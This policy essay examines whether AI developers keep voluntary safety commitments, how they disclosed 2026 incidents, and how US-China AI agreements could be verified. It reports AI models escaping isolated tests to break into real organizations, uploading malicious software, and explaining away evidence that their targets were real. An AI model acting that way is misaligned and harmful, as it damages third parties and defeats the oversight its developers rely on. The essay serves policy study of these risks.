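In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models and share information about risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers separately scored every company, using only evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

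The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of risk the commitment listed, and only they showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute examine their models. The commitment to label AI-made images and sound had the highest average score, 92%, but many companies met it only because their models produced neither.

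A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise without publishing anything about it. For example, companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, but a company with good security has reason not to describe it. The White House had not set up a procedure for checking whether companies complied.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised more. The twenty that eventually signed agreed to set limits on the risks they would accept, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not stay within those limits. They also promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. These failures are much clearer than the low scores on the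 White House commitments, because outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a document.

The twelve frameworks that companies have published are vague about holding models back. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded them on 65 criteria, drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard was demanding, since a company that copied the best practice from every framework would have scored only 54%. The grades cover what the documents promised, not what the companies did.

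Their findings on wording are more useful than the totals. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so a company could use a competitor's dangerous release to justify its own. Some companies weakened their promises in later versions without a clear justification. If two rival governments copied this language, neither could show that the other had broken the agreement.

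### Why promises at home are easier to keep

Developers face pressures at home that a rival government cannot apply. A California law, SB-53, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. The fine is small for a company that spends billions on computing, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. But a court could at least demand the company's records. Developers can also satisfy part of the European Union's AI law by signing a code of practice, under which they send their frameworks to EU officials.

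Friendly governments can sometimes examine a model themselves. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* adds that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and found no real-world harm. Anthropic is unlikely to give Chinese officials the same access, since it refused to let a Chinese think tank use Mythos.

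Rival governments might keep a promise to test models more reliably than the companies have, because each government could pass a law requiring all its developers to test. The Seoul promise was voluntary, so the eight companies that ignored it broke no law.

### When developers reported their own failures

A series of accidents in 2026 tested how readily developers disclose bad news. On 21 July OpenAI reported that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

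Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in which the company found three cases of Claude models breaking into real organizations. The models were looking for a hidden piece of information, and their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that had built the tests, had left the internet connection open. One model uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic published its findings within a week of discovering the incidents.

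Other disclosures took longer.

| Developer | Incident | Developer learned of it | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | 24 July | Public on 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | About August | Public in September |
| Google | May | Late July | Public on 18 September |
| OpenAI, Australian statistics portal | 18 June | Unclear | Australia told on 10 September |

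Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in tests that Irregular also ran. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google contacted the companies but confirmed the incidents publicly only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. Google thought the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026).

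In the Australian case, the intrusion came 12 weeks before the warning, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), though OpenAI may not have known about it for some of that time. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive and questioned the delay. OpenAI apologized and agreed to send its chief strategy officer before a parliamentary committee, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

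In several of these cases, developers reported their failures when somebody else already knew or was likely to find out. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, a shared contractor knew about incidents at several companies, and journalists reached Google's story first. The victims put little pressure on developers, because the two organizations Anthropic could reach at first had noticed nothing. Still, Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for some time, so its disclosure is also evidence of good faith.

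The fourth Anthropic case shows that outside review can help before it begins. Anthropic's search in July missed some test runs with internet access. The company noticed them while collecting records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, and then widened its search to about 481 million records. It has since given METR at least eight weeks to investigate, with permission to interview employees about confidential matters.

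OpenAI disclosed six further cases of worrying model behavior on 16 September and announced a new process for reporting such cases internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). These disclosures improve on the record that Wang and colleagues scored. But all the developers named in these reports are American. Outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese laboratories have had no such accidents or have kept them quiet.

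The accidents also show that an honest report can be wrong. Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not revealed behavior this serious. In July it blamed mainly operational mistakes, but by September it had concluded that its models had explained away evidence that their targets were real. A rival that received a reassuring test report and then learned of a break-in might conclude that the report was a lie. It could easily mistake a correction for a lie too.

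### What a warning would reveal

The planned US-China incident channel has no published threshold for reporting, though the United States had proposed warnings about incidents serious enough to be national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

If an unreleased American model escaped from a test and entered the computers that schedule ships at a Chinese port, a useful warning would tell China which computers the model had entered and how. China would learn that the United States had a model capable of this, and could repair the flaw the model had used. If American intelligence agencies were spying through the same flaw, the repair would end their access.

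Staying silent is also risky, because China might find the intrusion and take it for an attack. Suppose a misunderstanding would do the United States ten times as much harm as losing the secrets a warning would give away, and a warning would reliably prevent the misunderstanding. A warning is then worthwhile if the chance of discovery is above 10%. At 30%, the expected harm from silence is three times that from a warning, and at 5% it is half. Some of the victims in 2026 had noticed nothing, so a government might often judge the chance of discovery to be low.

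China would also have to believe the warning. A government caught spying could claim that an AI model had escaped from a test, and its victim would struggle to disprove it. A warning sent before the victim has noticed anything is more credible than an explanation afterward, because a spy would have no reason to reveal an undetected operation. The channel will therefore be most useful if the governments send warnings early, when their information is incomplete and they are most tempted to wait.

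### The argument for signing nothing

*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that the United States and China should talk about AI but avoid formal agreements. It argues that a lawful AI research program looks the same from outside as one that violates an agreement. A country could therefore cheat in secret and keep advancing while the agreement holds back the country that honors it, which may not find out until it has fallen behind.

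The R Street Institute cites two precedents. Japan left the naval treaty system of the 1920s after its rivals had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history.

The Soviet case is the closer match, since the Soviet Union cheated in secret while Japan announced its departure. But it is weaker evidence that a treaty harms the honest party than it seems, because the United States gave up little by signing. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. The convention's failure does show that a country can cheat for many years on a promise that no inspectors check.

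The argument is also much stronger for some of the four promises than for others. If American companies test their models and Chinese companies secretly do not, the Americans lose some time and money but learn how their own products could fail. Anthropic says it uses its hacking tests to design safeguards, and it would need those safeguards whatever China did. A developer that finds its model could help someone make a biological weapon protects its own country by fixing the problem.

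Holding back a model is different, because the company loses sales and the country may lose an advantage in research or war. The R Street Institute's argument is persuasive here. It would still apply if the promise were politically rather than legally binding, since a secret violation does the same damage either way. The institute does not object to warnings, and it supports crisis channels and voluntary norms.

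### Proposals for verification

The argument against signing would be much weaker if each side could check the other's compliance. Researchers have proposed several ways to check.

One option is to hire outside reviewers to check whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends considering methods that auditors use in finance. A company would first turn each vague promise into a specific control. For example, "we test our models" might become a rule that nobody can release a model until two managers have signed its test results. A reviewer could look for the signatures. These reviews could begin without new technology, but the United States and China would need to agree on reviewers whom both trusted with company secrets.

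Other proposals are designed for states. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical tools were not yet feasible, but that access, such as inspectors' visits to data centers, could often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, proposes six layers of checks so that one can catch what another misses. They include security features built into AI chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and protection for whistleblowers. Many questions remain about how to carry out such checks.

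Tools of this kind might eventually confirm that a developer was using the same model it had tested. Software can turn a model's weights into a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The testers would record the code, and a device in the data center would compare it with the code of the model running there. Neither side would have to hand over the weights, but each would have to trust that the device worked and leaked nothing beyond the code. The check would also miss a model running on chips the other side did not know about.

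A matching code also would not show that the tests were good. To judge that, testers would need to see how the developer had questioned the model and what it had answered, so monitoring would again conflict with secrecy. Whistleblowers could reveal suppressed results, but an employee of a secret government laboratory would risk prison.

Some developers now want such checks. In September 2026 Anthropic supported a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing the most advanced AI. Its agreement with METR is a small working example of outside scrutiny, but Anthropic chose METR and can decide whether to extend the agreement.

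### Predictions

A promise to run agreed tests before release would probably hold for the largest developers' public models. Developers would most likely breach it by rushing the tests or by testing a slightly different version than the one they release, and the other side would rarely notice. If developers kept more of their best models for internal use, the promise would matter less unless it also covered those models.

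A promise to report test results truthfully would probably hold for routine results and fail for the most alarming ones. A government that learned that its newest model could disable a power grid would have strong reasons to classify the finding. Reports would be more reliable if developers published them, because employees, customers and other researchers could then challenge them.

The first promise to break down would probably be the one to hold back a model that fails its tests. A developer would be more likely to change the standard than to violate it openly. It could add a safeguard and declare the risk acceptable, or keep the model off the market while using it for its own research. A developer might still hold back a model for its own reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026.

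Governments would probably keep a promise to warn each other when an accident was spreading into the other country or was about to become public. They would rarely report an accident that involved an intelligence service or a secret model. If a country answered the first serious warning with sanctions or a public accusation, the country that sent it would be much less likely to send another.
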